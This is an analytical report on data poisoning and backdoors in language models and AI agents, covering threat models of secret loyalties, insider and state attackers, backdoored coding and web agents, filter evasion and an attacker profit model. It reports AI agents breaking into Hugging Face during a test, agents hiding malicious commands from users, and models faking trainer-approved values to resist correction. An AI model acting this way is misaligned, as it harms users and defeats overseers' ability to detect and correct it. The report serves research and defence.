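It is unclear which trend would continue in larger models. The two teams tested models of overlapping sizes, but they taught different behaviours, wrote the poison differently and trained the models differently afterwards. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, but they acknowledge that nobody can confirm this without much larger training runs.

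### How far this reaches towards a frontier model

Somewhat larger models can learn triggers in pretraining. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of French and English models, the largest of which has 24 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, nearly eight times as much text as the largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiment. Its developers added harmless triggers to the training data that make the model switch language. But they controlled the data, so their result doesn't show whether an outsider's text would have got in.

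Outsiders also can't tell how well commercial filters work, because the leading companies keep them private. Dolma 3's filters are public, so Graf and colleagues could measure them, and an attacker could test poisoned text against them. A company that discards comment sections would eliminate the chance of poison entering its training data through them, while one that crawls more widely and filters less could raise that chance above 0.13%. Many developers also end pretraining with a phase that gives extra weight to high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how this affects poison planted earlier.

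An attacker would face the same uncertainty with less information. Months may pass between posting the text and the release of a model trained on it, and if the trigger then fails, the attacker can't tell whether the crawler missed the text, a filter removed it or later training erased the effect. If jailbreak text on GitHub changed DeepSeek-R1, as has been claimed, it would be a real example of posted text getting through collection, filtering and training to affect a released model, but nobody has published the control tests that could confirm the claim.

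A developer could measure the early steps without harming anyone. Volunteer website owners could put harmless marked sentences in their own comment sections, and the developer could search its training data for them months later. That would replace the simulated survival rates with real ones for at least one private pipeline.

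## Threat analyses of insiders, intruders and states

An attacker inside an AI company doesn't have to guess which pages a crawler will copy or what a filter will remove. Little public evidence exists about such attacks on models, and nobody has publicly shown that an insider or a state put a backdoor into one. People who study these attacks therefore rely on threat analysis, reasoning from what an attacker could do, why the attacker might want to, and what similar attackers have done. For example, state hackers have secretly altered ordinary software before its maker shipped it, and one company has accused an intern of disrupting its model training.

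Threat analysis is weaker evidence than a scan or an experiment, because it depends on which precedents the analyst picks and on steps that nobody has observed. *AI Integrity*, which Banerjee and Aarne wrote for the think tank IAPS, opens with a scenario set in late 2028. In it, Chinese intelligence officers steal the login details of engineers at a leading AI company, learn how the company filters its training data, and fill public code repositories with poisoned data designed to pass those filters. The company's next coding agent adds subtle flaws to software whenever it sees signs of an American project, and nobody finds out for nine months.

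At least six steps must succeed for the attack to work. The attackers must get in, understand the filters and get their text collected. The model must then learn the behaviour, the company's tests must miss it, and customers must adopt the agent. If each step had an independent 80% chance, the whole plan would work about 26% of the time (0.8^6). But a state can try repeatedly and by several routes. Nobody has published measurements of these chances for a frontier developer, so the scenario is useful for identifying where a company is exposed but not for estimating how likely the attack is to succeed.

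### Sabotage, backdoors and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. They expect benchmarks and performance monitoring to reveal most sabotage. They also think attackers are unlikely to invest much in sabotage yet, because AI is not central to weapons development, though they expect that to change.

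Banerjee and Aarne divide subversion into three grades. The simplest is a systematic bias, such as a slant towards the Chinese Communist Party whenever politics comes up. It could do widespread harm, but testers can find it by asking enough political questions, because it is always present. The second grade is a basic backdoor, such as one that makes a coding model add vulnerabilities only to US government software, or one that stops a military drone from engaging targets with a certain marking. They consider basic backdoors feasible now, and the laboratory results support this view, at least where the attacker controls the training.

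The most sophisticated grade is the secret loyalty, in which a model would advance the interests of a hidden principal, such as a government or a company executive, and decide for itself when and how to act. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the intelligence, independence and awareness of their own situation to do this, but might soon acquire them.

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) places such models on two scales, based on when they act on their loyalty and what they can do for their principal. The first runs from acting only after a password to looking for opportunities in every conversation. The second runs from a single fixed action to anything the model predicts would help its principal. A basic backdoor is narrow on both scales. Researchers have built narrow loyalties, but whether current methods can produce broader ones is an open question.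 A loyalty that is always active has no trigger, so it isn't strictly a backdoor, though it could still be dangerous.

The agenda also cites Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's opinions, but this is a poor example of a secret loyalty. The agenda's definition requires that someone intentionally caused the behaviour, and xAI called it unintended. Users could also see the searches.

### Who might attack, and how

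Banerjee and Aarne consider four kinds of attacker. The likelihoods are their own judgements, without figures.

| Attacker | Probable route | What holds the attacker back | Banerjee and Aarne's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Hacking, recruited employees, compromised suppliers | Diplomatic costs and retaliation | Most likely |
| Insiders | Their own access to training systems and data | Prosecution | Moderately likely |
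| AI agents with goals their developers did not intend | Tampering with the training of a successor they help to build | Too little ability at the time of writing | Possible in the near future |
| Terrorist groups | Poisoning public datasets | Small budgets and limited skill | Moderately likely to try, less likely than a state to succeed |

The argument that states are a threat rests on precedents such as Stuxnet, which sabotaged a nuclear programme, and Triton, which attacked industrial control systems. Both are good evidence that states will secretly tamper with technology that matters to them, but neither involved an AI model.

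Banerjee and Aarne leave out criminals who want money, because ransomware and data theft pay better for less effort. The campaigns on Hugging Face have fit that view so far, since the password thieves and cryptocurrency miners there used ordinary malware.

What an attacker can achieve depends heavily on access. Banerjee (2025) argues in *Secretly loyal AIs* that an outsider who poisons pretraining data can see little of what happens to it and would probably manage only a basic backdoor. Fine-tuning data comes mostly from private sources, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check it less carefully than web text, which would help an insider. An insider could also read the filtering program and write poisoned data to get past it.

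They illustrate the problem with filtering by supposing that 287,000 tokens of poison are enough to plant a backdoor. If a filter removes 99.9% of the poison, the attacker has to supply 1,000 times as much, or 287 million tokens. That is still only 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens.

But the calculation assumes the filter misses one document in a thousand at random, and a real filter is more likely to catch or miss whole types of document. It might remove all the poison if it recognises the attacker's style, or let nearly all of it through if the attacker has studied how it works. The starting figure also comes from the experiments with gibberish, and Hu and colleagues needed far more poison to teach a model a malicious command.

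An insider might skip the poisoning and replace the finished model with a tampered copy. In principle, the company has a simple defence, which is to record a digital fingerprint of the approved weights and regularly check that the model in service still matches it. This is harder during training because the weights change constantly, so there is no fixed version to compare them with.

Among insiders, Banerjee and Aarne single out senior executives, who can often override security rules and pass off unusual access as legitimate business. Junior engineers have less authority but work directly with the data and the weights, and their actions attract less attention.

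### What the forecasts assume about future models

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note that describes itself as rough, is mostly about models more capable than those of its time. It considers three attacks:

- A model is secretly loyal all the time.
- A password makes the model loyal, and copies that have seen the password pass it on to other copies.
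- A password removes the model's safety rules, and an insider uses the unrestricted model to help build a loyalty into later ones.

The note assumes that these attacks could be catastrophic only once AI matches human experts at AI research. A loyal model could then tamper with the training of its successor, and that successor with the training of the next, until all the company's most advanced systems served the hidden principal. The threat from a basic backdoor doesn't depend on this assumption, since a coding tool that inserts vulnerabilities can do harm without being able to do AI research.

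Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, names three conditions for a catastrophe. The attacker must be able to train the intended loyalty into the model, the model must be able to hide it, and the model must have enough ability and access to act on it. Banerjee thinks attackers can already do this training, or nearly can, and is least certain that a model could hide its loyalty.

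Training can also produce a broader loyalty than the attacker intended. An attacker who wanted a model to favour North Korea in a few conversations might get one that supports authoritarian governments everywhere, which people would notice. Banerjee cites two experiments in which narrow loyalties did not spread in this way.

The loyalty also has to last. If an attacker plants it in the ninth month of a year-long training run, the remaining three months may remove it. Banerjee therefore argues that the attacker would have to train the model to resist correction, for instance by pretending to have the values its trainers want. Even a loyalty planted at the end of training might not last, because companies keep updating their models after release.

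Banerjee expects attackers to wait until AI can automate AI research, partly because they would need its help to carry out the attack. If so, the lack of known cases today is weak evidence about the later risk. The forecast is also hard to test, because the absence of attacks now is equally consistent with the view that nobody will ever attempt one.

The analysts disagree about whether a company would notice a secret loyalty. Forethought thinks tests of a model's behaviour could probably catch one today, whereas Banerjee and Aarne think such tests are unlikely to find even a basic backdoor. In an experiment described in the research agenda, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained Qwen-2.5 models to favour a principal under specific conditions. With realistic levels of access, auditors who could only observe the models' behaviour failed to tell these models from ordinary ones. Asking the models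 directly never worked, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind of loyalty to look for.

The two views may be about different kinds of loyalty. A loyalty that affects every conversation gives testers thousands of chances to notice it, while a narrow one gives them very few. An attacker who wants broad influence therefore takes a greater risk of discovery, unless the model can recognise tests and behave well during them.

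Banerjee gives several reasons a secret loyalty should still be easier to defend against than bad goals that arise by accident. A secret loyalty has a beneficiary, so testers can work through a list of suspects, about 25 of them high priority by Banerjee's estimate. A single attacker is also unlikely to infiltrate every leading company, so models from different companies could check each other's work. That safeguard would weaken if one company pulled far ahead, which Banerjee considers more likely than not.

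Forethought's most immediate concern is an attack that would require no advance in AI. In its note, Forethought suspects that frontier companies do not yet reliably stop people from swapping a deployed model for another. If that is right, an insider could fine-tune a disloyal copy and deploy it without poisoning any of the company's data. The note cites no case of this happening.

### The ByteDance intern

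The best-known allegation against an insider concerns ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024, ByteDance announced that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training. Wu (2024), in *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training*, relays a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian that the intern was frustrated with how the team allocated resources and put destructive code into shared models. Training became unstable and produced disappointing results, but the engineers who investigated couldn't find the cause.

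ByteDance then sued for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million. It dismissed rumours that the case had involved more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost it millions of dollars as "seriously exaggerated", according to Mo and Goh (2024) of Reuters. The company says that the tampering took place in June and July and affected a research project but no official ones. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the intern repeatedly denied involvement, so the public account comes largely from one side of a lawsuit.

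If ByteDance's account is right, the tampering was sabotage rather than a backdoor, because it disrupted training without putting a trigger or hidden behaviour into a finished product. The case would still support the view that a junior person with ordinary access can interfere with training. It would also qualify Banerjee and Aarne's expectation that sabotage is fairly easy to detect, because the team could see that something was wrong without knowing that someone had caused it.

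The alleged motive also doesn't fit their reasoning about states. An angry employee may spoil a training run even if a government would have no strategic reason to do so. A backdoor would require more patience, since the insider has to keep the model working well and wait for a later benefit. The ByteDance case offers no evidence that anyone has tried to plant one.

### SolarWinds, XZ Utils and Hugging Face

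The American company SolarWinds makes software that businesses use to monitor their computer systems. According to SecurityWeek, hackers whom the United States and other countries have linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company in 2019 or earlier. They took control of the automated system that built its Orion product and, in October 2019, began testing whether they could add code to Orion. They then shipped malicious updates from March to June 2020. Up to 18,000 customers could have downloaded the updates, but SolarWinds says that the attackers hacked fewer than 100.

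This is the closest precedent for a state planting something in a model. The attackers entered the developer's production process, rehearsed for about five months, used the normal update channel, and apparently targeted only a small fraction of the customers they could have reached. A backdoor with a well-chosen trigger would allow the same selectivity.

XZ Utils, a set of compression tools used on Linux systems, is a precedent for insiders abusing a project's trust. On 29 March 2024, Freund (2024) announced in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that official releases contained a backdoor. The person who had added the code had also discussed supposed fixes on several mailing lists, so Freund thought this person was more likely to be involved than to have had their computer hacked. Delalande (2024) replied the same day, hoping that recent proposed changes to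 the Linux kernel involving the same person would get extra scrutiny.

Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explains that most of the malicious code was in the project's public repository, disguised as test files. Another part was only in the packages that people downloaded, so someone who read the repository would have seen nothing wrong. The first compromised release came out in late February, about a month before the discovery.

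Freund found the backdoor because remote logins were using too much processor time and a debugging tool was reporting errors. A backdoor in a model's weights need not leave such clues. Changing the weights doesn't change how many calculations the model performs, so the tampered model can run as fast as the original. Once Freund became suspicious, other people could read the code and work out what it did, which they can't do with weights.

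Software backdoors are easier to maintain than model backdoors, because added code keeps working until somebody removes it, whereas later training may erase a backdoor in a model.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that they had tampered with public models, and the company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reported no affected customer-facing models. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that the agents did obtain permission to change some of the company's systems. The case is therefore a precedent for getting into AI infrastructure but not for altering a model there.

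### Which steps have precedents

Attackers have gained access to developers and shipped tampered products through the developers' normal channels, so there are precedents for the parts of a state-level implant that resemble ordinary espionage. The evidence that a hidden behaviour can survive training and escape testing comes from experiments, mostly on models much smaller than those a state would want to target. There is no precedent, in real attacks or in experiments, for a loyalty that spreads from one model to its successors.

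| Step | Precedent in real attacks | Evidence for a backdoor in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the developer, or recruit someone there | SolarWinds; Hugging Face, by AI agents | The same methods would apply |
| Interfere with training from inside | ByteDance, alleged and disputed | No public case of a planted backdoor |
| Make the behaviour last through later training | None; software has no such step | Laboratory only, with mixed results |
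| Get the product past the developer's checks | SolarWinds and XZ Utils | Laboratory only |
| Deliver it through the normal release channel | SolarWinds and XZ Utils | No public case, but no special obstacle |
| Use it against chosen victims | SolarWinds | Laboratory only |
| Pass a secret loyalty on to later models | None | Conjecture |

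## Experiments with backdoored agents

A backdoor can do more damage in an agent than in a classifier or a chatbot, because an agent's output can be a command that a computer carries out. Researchers have built agents that respond to a trigger by leaking customers' details, deleting a user's files or letting an outsider control the user's machine, though only in test environments. But an attacker can often get an agent without a backdoor to do the same things by planting instructions in something it reads, so a backdoor adds less risk than one might infer from the attack success rates.

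### How an agent turns text into actions

A program called a harness connects the model to its tools. At each step, the harness gives the model the user's request, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model replies with either a message to the user or a tool call, which names a tool and gives its inputs, such as a command to run. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the record and prompts the model again. Commands often run with the user's permissions.

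A backdoored agent can cause harm directly, whereas the harm from a backdoored traffic-sign detector depends on what the car does with the wrong label. The agent can, for example, read a password file and send it to a stranger in two tool calls.

Tools also make the trigger easier to deliver. ProjectDiscovery's greeting had to appear in the user's message, but an agent also reads web pages, files and search results that other people wrote, and any of these can contain the trigger.

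### Customer-service and web agents

Developers often train an agent by fine-tuning a cheaper "student" model on traces, which are records of what a strong "teacher" model saw and did while performing tasks. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) tested three ways an attacker could use this process to plant a backdoor. The attacker could supply poisoned traces, publish a base model that already has a backdoor, or put hostile instructions in a web page or tool that the teacher uses, so that the teacher's own traces contain the bad behaviour.

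The team used two standard tests. In τ-Bench, an agent handles requests from simulated customers, and in WebArena it carries out tasks on websites. In both, the hidden behaviour was to send private information to the attacker's server.

| Route | Attack success, customer service | Attack success, web |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned traces | 97.1% with 100 poisoned examples added to 4,000 | 99.1% with 454 added to about 45,000 |
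| Backdoored base model, then clean fine-tuning | Above 90% | 100% |
| Poisoned environment | 100% with 200 poisoned examples in 4,000 | 91.7% with 1,242 in about 54,000 |

The attack using poisoned traces had a sharp threshold. In the customer-service test, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, 80 produced an attack success rate of 1%, and 100 produced 97%. A filter that caught a fifth of those 100 examples might have stopped the attack, though an attacker who expected this could add more. With 200 examples, the backdoor worked about 47% of the time in a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% of the time in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

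The wording of the trigger also mattered. When 5% of the web examples were poisoned, a trigger in ordinary language worked 98.2% of the time, while a string of random-looking identifiers of the same length worked 8.4% of the time. This gives an attacker good reason to use natural wording, which is also less conspicuous.

In Boisvert and colleagues' experiments, clean fine-tuning hardly weakened the backdoors in the base models, even when the team used the original web training data with the poison removed. By contrast, ordinary programming work greatly weakened the backdoors in the coding agents that Zhan and colleagues tested. Boisvert and colleagues used unusually high poisoning rates, 50% for customer service and 25% for the web. That may explain the difference, but neither team varied the rate to find out.

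In the poisoned-environment attack, the attacker never touches the training data. For the web version, the team hid instructions in pages the teacher visited, and the resulting traces still passed two rounds of checking by other AI models. However, the team chose how many pages to poison, and on the open web one attacker would probably control a much smaller share of the pages a teacher visits.

The poisoned agents still did their ordinary work. Agents trained on poisoned traces completed about as many tasks as agents trained on clean ones. In a poisoned environment, training raised the customer-service agent's task success from 22.6% to 43.8% and the web agent's from 0.6% to 16.3%. These figures compare each agent before and after training, so they don't show that poison improves performance. But a developer could see the agent improve and have no reason to suspect it.

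### How the defences did

Boisvert and colleagues first tried to remove the poisoned examples before training. They ran four guardrail models, which are built to flag unsafe content, over the data. None caught more than 8% of the directly poisoned examples. The one with the highest detection rate in the customer-service data also flagged 52% of the clean examples there, many of which contained addresses and card details that it treated as unsafe.

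A guardrail model called AprielGuard did better on the web data from the poisoned environment, where the hostile instructions were still visible. It caught 69% of the poisoned examples and flagged no clean ones. The team argues that the nearly 400 examples it missed would still be enough for an attack. That goes beyond the team's results. The smallest number of poisoned web examples they report as highly effective is 454, though they found that 225 could have some effect.

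A defence that looks for unusual patterns inside the model detected every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and every harmless web task, so its alarms would not help an operator identify attacks.

The team also used GPT-5 models to judge each action as the agent worked. GPT-5 mini caught every attack on the web without a false alarm, but in customer service it caught none and wrongly flagged 89% of harmless cases. Sending a customer's details to another server can be a legitimate part of a job, so recognising theft requires the context of the whole task. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may perform better.

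A simpler defence, allowing the agents to send data only to approved addresses, would have kept the stolen data from reaching the attacker in these tests. The agents had a tool that could send data to any address, and the researchers had themselves added this ability to the web agent. Boisvert and colleagues reply that an attacker could instead train the agent to misuse email, delete data or change account permissions. That is plausible, but the attacker would have to know in advance which tools the victim's agent has.

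### Coding agents

Coding agents are an attractive target because running commands is part of their job. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned in *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead such agents to run an attacker's code. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, which reports a detailed experiment with the same kind of attack.

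Syros and colleagues put backdoors into Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. The trigger was an invented keyword that the agent came across in a file or file name while doing a routine job, such as finding unfinished tasks in a project. One version of the backdoor deleted the project's files, another installed a program that reported every later command to the attacker, and a third opened a connection through which the attacker could control the machine. In the last two versions, the agent also completed the user's job, and its final reply could leave out the extra command.

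The training data included about 2,400 correctly solved programming tasks. In the stronger version of the attack, the team added about 1,200 poisoned examples, one for every two clean ones. It paired each poisoned example with a copy that lacked the trigger and the malicious command, to teach the model not to issue the command without the trigger. Poisoned examples therefore made up about a quarter of the final mixture.

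On tasks like those in training, the backdoor worked at least 86% of the time, even with half as much poisoned data. On five unfamiliar software projects, it worked in 33% to 63% of trials with the smaller amount, depending on the model and the hidden command, and in 84% to 95% with the larger amount. Testing a backdoor only on familiar tasks can therefore make it look far more reliable than it would be for a real attacker.

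The dose is also much larger than the 100 examples that worked in customer service. Syros and colleagues tested only these two doses, so a smaller dose might be enough for some coding attacks.

The training examples included reasoning in which the model noted the trigger and decided to issue the malicious command. When the team removed that reasoning, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero in the larger one. Defenders could therefore spot the attack as it happens by reading the agent's reasoning, though this may not keep working. Syros and colleagues cite other work in which a poisoned model produced the attacker's output while its visible reasoning looked harmless.

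Planting the backdoor made the agents worse at ordinary programming, so the team used brief reinforcement learning on clean tasks to restore their performance. The table shows average percentage scores on two programming benchmarks and the success rate of the version that reports the user's commands.

| Model | Stage | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
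| 4 billion parameters | Original | 31.0 | 42.9 | – |
| | With backdoor | 24.1 | 38.1 | 94.8 |
| | After reinforcement learning | 35.6 | 40.9 | 96.2 |
| 9 billion parameters | Original | 40.9 | 54.3 | – |
| | With backdoor | 35.8 | 47.4 | 84.1 |
| | After reinforcement learning | 36.5 | 47.3 | 83.8 |

Syros and colleagues conclude that the extra training recovers most or all of the lost ability. For the larger model, this holds only if one excludes tasks on which the agent ran out of time. When those tasks are included, its score on SWE-bench Verified stayed seven points below the original model's, and a user would count an unfinished task as a failure. The smaller model beat its original version on TerminalBench-Lite, which could help an attacker advertise it. But the original had not received the extra reinforcement learning, which might have improved it too.

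An attacker who publishes a model can't choose which harness people run it in. The team made the poisoned examples with Anthropic's Claude Code, where the backdoored models succeeded in 97% and 91% of trials. Success fell to 74% and 77% in an open-source harness called Pi, and to 37% and 63% in OpenAI's Codex, which uses a different format for commands.

The team also deliberately restricted the attack to one harness by training the models to act only if the keyword appeared and the harness offered a tool specific to Claude Code. When both conditions were met, the attack succeeded in 63% of trials with the smaller model and 95% with the larger. It never succeeded when the tool was missing. A company that tested the model in a harness without that tool would therefore not trigger the attack, even if it happened to try the right keyword.

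An attacker can also plant such a backdoor without training the model. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes an attack called Lazarus, which edits fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a network. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that the researchers chose rarely active neurons and reprogrammed them to detect a trigger and force the model to output a command. In one example the trigger was a change of date, which happens without any action by the attacker. However, the attacker needs permission to alter the stored weights, and Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

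### What a backdoor adds to prompt injection

Coding agents can obey hostile instructions in outside text, as Grok did. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* describes a June 2026 demonstration in which Mozilla's 0DIN team prepared a harmless-looking code repository. When Claude Code followed the routine setup steps, it could fetch and run a hidden command that gave an outsider control of the developer's computer. Syros and colleagues got this result, among others, from a backdoor, but 0DIN's attack worked without anyone installing a tampered model.

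Coding agents have also installed untrusted code at real companies. Some websites publish files called llms.txt for AI systems to read. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* describes researchers who examined 8,265 of these files and found 120 that pointed to software packages or web domains nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of the names and uploaded packages that would contact their server when run. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company contacted the server, and a few dozen more responses followed from large companies and start-ups. Agents including Claude and Codex had installed the packages. The websites' owners had apparently made mistakes, so the agents ran a stranger's code even though nobody had tampered with their weights or given them a hostile instruction.

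Attackers can also use malicious add-ons for agents, or plant ordinary malware where agents' users will open it. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reports that attackers planted such malware in Microsoft's own code repositories.

Few experiments measure what a backdoor adds to these methods. Boisvert and colleagues measured this for the poisoned environment, where the trigger was itself a hostile instruction, by giving that instruction to the student models before and after the poisoned training. Hu and colleagues, whose agents learned a malicious command during pretraining, gave their triggers to models trained without the poisoned data. The table shows the results for their largest model, with 32 tries per prompt.

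| What the agent reads | Without the backdoor | With the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile instruction, customer service | 17% | 100% |
| Hostile instruction, web | 41% | 91.7% |
| File path containing a company's name | 0% | 92.7% |
| Rare string of symbols | 0% | 10.5% |

The first two rows show that poisoned training can make an existing weakness much worse. But an attacker who fails with one instruction can plant another. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of succeeding, at least one of thirteen attempts would succeed about 91% of the time (1 − 0.83^13). Repeated attempts on the same agent are not independent, and each one leaves more suspicious text for someone to find, but they can still make up for much of the difference that poisoning makes.

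The number of people who run the tampered model matters more. Suppose an attacker can get text in front of 1,000 agents and an injected instruction works on 17% of them. A backdoor that always worked would claim as many victims only if 170 of the agents ran the attacker's model. If better training reduced the success rate of injection to one in 1,000, a single agent running the tampered model would match it. Backdoors therefore become more attractive to attackers as ordinary models get better at ignoring hostile instructions.

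A backdoor has a clearer advantage over prompt injection when the trigger is innocent text, such as a file path. A filter that searches for hostile instructions won't catch the trigger, because a path contains no instruction. The path may also already be in the victim's own files, which allows an attack that prompt injection can't make, on an agent that never reads anything from outsiders.

Boisvert and colleagues argue that backdoors could do more harm in agents, partly because many products depend on a few models, so one compromised model could affect thousands of deployments. But models that widely used come mostly from large developers, and the experiments used small open-weight models that the researchers controlled. Wide use of the same model also helps attackers who rely on prompt injection, because an instruction that works on one copy will probably work on the others.

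Some attacks persist without changing the weights. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) examines coding agents that improve themselves by rewriting their own tools after attempting practice tasks. The attacker puts security flaws in the tasks so that the agent might copy them into its tools. Most of the flaws did not carry over. For example, when the poisoned tasks evaluated formulas unsafely, the agent proposed a tool that evaluated them safely. Two flaws did carry over with both models tested, including one that turned off the check on a server's identity. The experiment modified the prompt that tells the agent how to diagnose its weaknesses, so an unmodified agent might behave differently.

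### Permissions and logs

According to Pogorelec, Microsoft recommends that an agent should have only the permissions it needs, run code in a sandbox with limited network access, and get a person's approval before it takes a high-impact action. These precautions limit both prompt injection and backdoors, because both attacks have to go through the same tools. They also weaken the argument that agents make backdoors more dangerous, since the worst outcomes in the experiments depended on agents that could run commands freely. Syros and colleagues explicitly excluded settings in which a person intervenes.

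But permissions can't block an action that the agent's job requires. A customer-service agent has to read customers' details, and a coding agent has to write code. A backdoor that inserts a subtle vulnerability, as in *Sleeper Agents*, needs no unusual permission and produces no suspicious command. Hu and colleagues trained their agents to produce one fixed command. It is still unknown whether poisoned pretraining data could teach an agent to write flaws suited to each program it edits.

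A log of the agent's tool calls helps investigators after either a prompt injection or a backdoor attack. After a prompt injection, the text the agent read before it acted should contain the hostile instruction. If a backdoor had an innocent-looking trigger, the log would contain the malicious command but nothing that explains it, so an investigator might blame a random error, especially if the backdoor worked only some of the time.

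### How to separate the two risks

A better experiment would train two copies of a model on the same traces, but add poison to the set for only one of them. Both agents would read three versions of each page: an ordinary one, one with the trigger alone, and one with a hostile instruction. The difference between the two agents on each version would measure what the backdoor adds. Boisvert and colleagues compared their poisoned agents with untrained models, so clean training might account for part of the increase from 17% to 100%, for instance by making the agents more likely to use tools. The comparison should also include the permissions, filters and approvals that companies use, because a backdoor adds little practical risk if those stop it as often as they stop prompt injection.

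After a real incident, investigators could replay the agent's record using the original developer's untampered model. If that model also issues the malicious command, prompt injection is enough to explain it. If only the suspect model issues the command, investigators could remove pieces of the text until the command disappears, which would identify the trigger. They would need to repeat each test many times, because the same model can respond differently to the same text.

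The replay works only if the company has kept an exact copy of the model and everything the agent read, not just the commands it ran. A supplier that hosts the model may have replaced it before anyone attempts the replay.

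## Costs and returns compared with ordinary intrusion

Even a backdoor that works well may be a poor choice for an attacker, who could instead steal a login or publish a malicious software package. The two large campaigns described below, which targeted users of AI tools in 2026, relied on ordinary code and plain text. A rough calculation of expected profit helps explain why the attackers chose those methods and what would have to change before a backdoor in a model's weights became more profitable.

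### The attacker's calculation

For an attack aimed at N potential victims, the expected profit is roughly:

profit = N × P(adopt) × P(trigger) × P(payload) × V − C − P(exposed) × L

The first three probabilities are that a target installs the model, that the trigger then reaches it, and that the payload works without being blocked. V is the value of one success, C is the cost of the attack, and L is what the attacker loses, such as accounts and servers, if somebody discovers the attack.

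*Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, applies the same logic to all crime for money on the internet. The average gain, counting failed attempts, has to exceed the average cost, which includes finding suitable victims and turning access into cash, often the hard part. The article mentions a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) adds that knowing a dog's name may occasionally open its owner's bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost far more than they are worth.

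The table compares two hypothetical campaigns to steal logins from software developers. The numbers are illustrative, though two of the costs are based on real figures. The security company Koi (2026) reports that criminals rent out one password-stealing program for $500 to $1,000 a month, and ProjectDiscovery spent less than $50 on its backdoor. Neither column includes the attacker's time.

| Illustrative factor | Backdoored model | Malicious package |
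|---|---|---|
| Developers who come across it (N) | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| P(adopt) | 0.5% | 1% |
| P(trigger) | 10% | 100% (runs on installation) |
| P(payload) | 80% | 80% |
| Successful thefts | 40 | 800 |
| Return at $50 per theft | $2,000 | $40,000 |
| Cost (C) | $1,050 | $1,000 |
| P(exposed) × L | 50% × $1,000 = $500 | 90% × $1,000 = $900 |
| Expected profit | $450 | $38,100 |

Backdooring a model is profitable, but an attacker who chose it over ordinary intrusion would make over $37,000 less. The profit from the backdoored model would rise by $50 if the backdoor cost nothing to implant, by $500 if the payload always worked, by $2,000 if the model had twice as many adopters, and by $18,000 if the trigger always arrived.

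Doubling any of the three probabilities would double the return. The probabilities of adoption and delivery matter most because they are so low that they have the most room to rise. Laboratory backdoors already work most of the time, so their success rate can't increase much.

An attacker can improve delivery by sending the trigger by email. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) describes an organisation that unknowingly uses a backdoored model to summarise incoming messages and support tickets. The attacker sends a few sentences in the style of the Bible, and the model adds the attacker's link to its summary. This makes delivery easy, but the attacker still has to work out which organisations use the model.

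Finding organisations that use a backdoored model can be difficult for an attacker when few of them do. Suppose one organisation in 10,000 uses the model, and each attempt takes so much work that one in 20 must reach a user for the attack to be worthwhile. By the reasoning in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, the attacker needs a visible sign that is about 500 times more common among users of the model than among other organisations (1/20 divided by 1/10,000).

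### Earlier economic analyses of poisoning

Little economic analysis of poisoning has been published, and the fullest example takes the defender's point of view. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) asked when a company should pay for a model that resists attack. They multiplied the probability of each kind of attack by the damage it would do. They expected poisoning to do great damage but put its probability at about zero, even for an attacker who knew everything about the victim's system. They argued that such an attacker would have easier ways to do harm.

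They arrived at the zero by judgement rather than measurement. They also assumed that an attacker who had to alter a great deal of data would do better to spend the effort elsewhere. *Mithridates* (2023), which presents a method for testing how well training systems resist backdoors, similarly assumed that the attacker's costs were roughly proportional to the amount of data compromised. That may still be true, but the 250-document experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that a huge training set protects less than it seemed to in 2023.

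*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicted that better defences would make poisoning more expensive and might discourage attackers altogether. The public demonstrations of 2026 were cheap, but they are not good evidence against this prediction because their makers trained the models themselves and had no defences to get past.

A more careful attack costs more. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) examines how an attacker can select the most effective examples to poison when a customer fine-tunes a model through an online service. On one small benchmark, a successful attack took about 76 hours of graphics-card time. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that is about $230, which would still be a small expense for most attackers.

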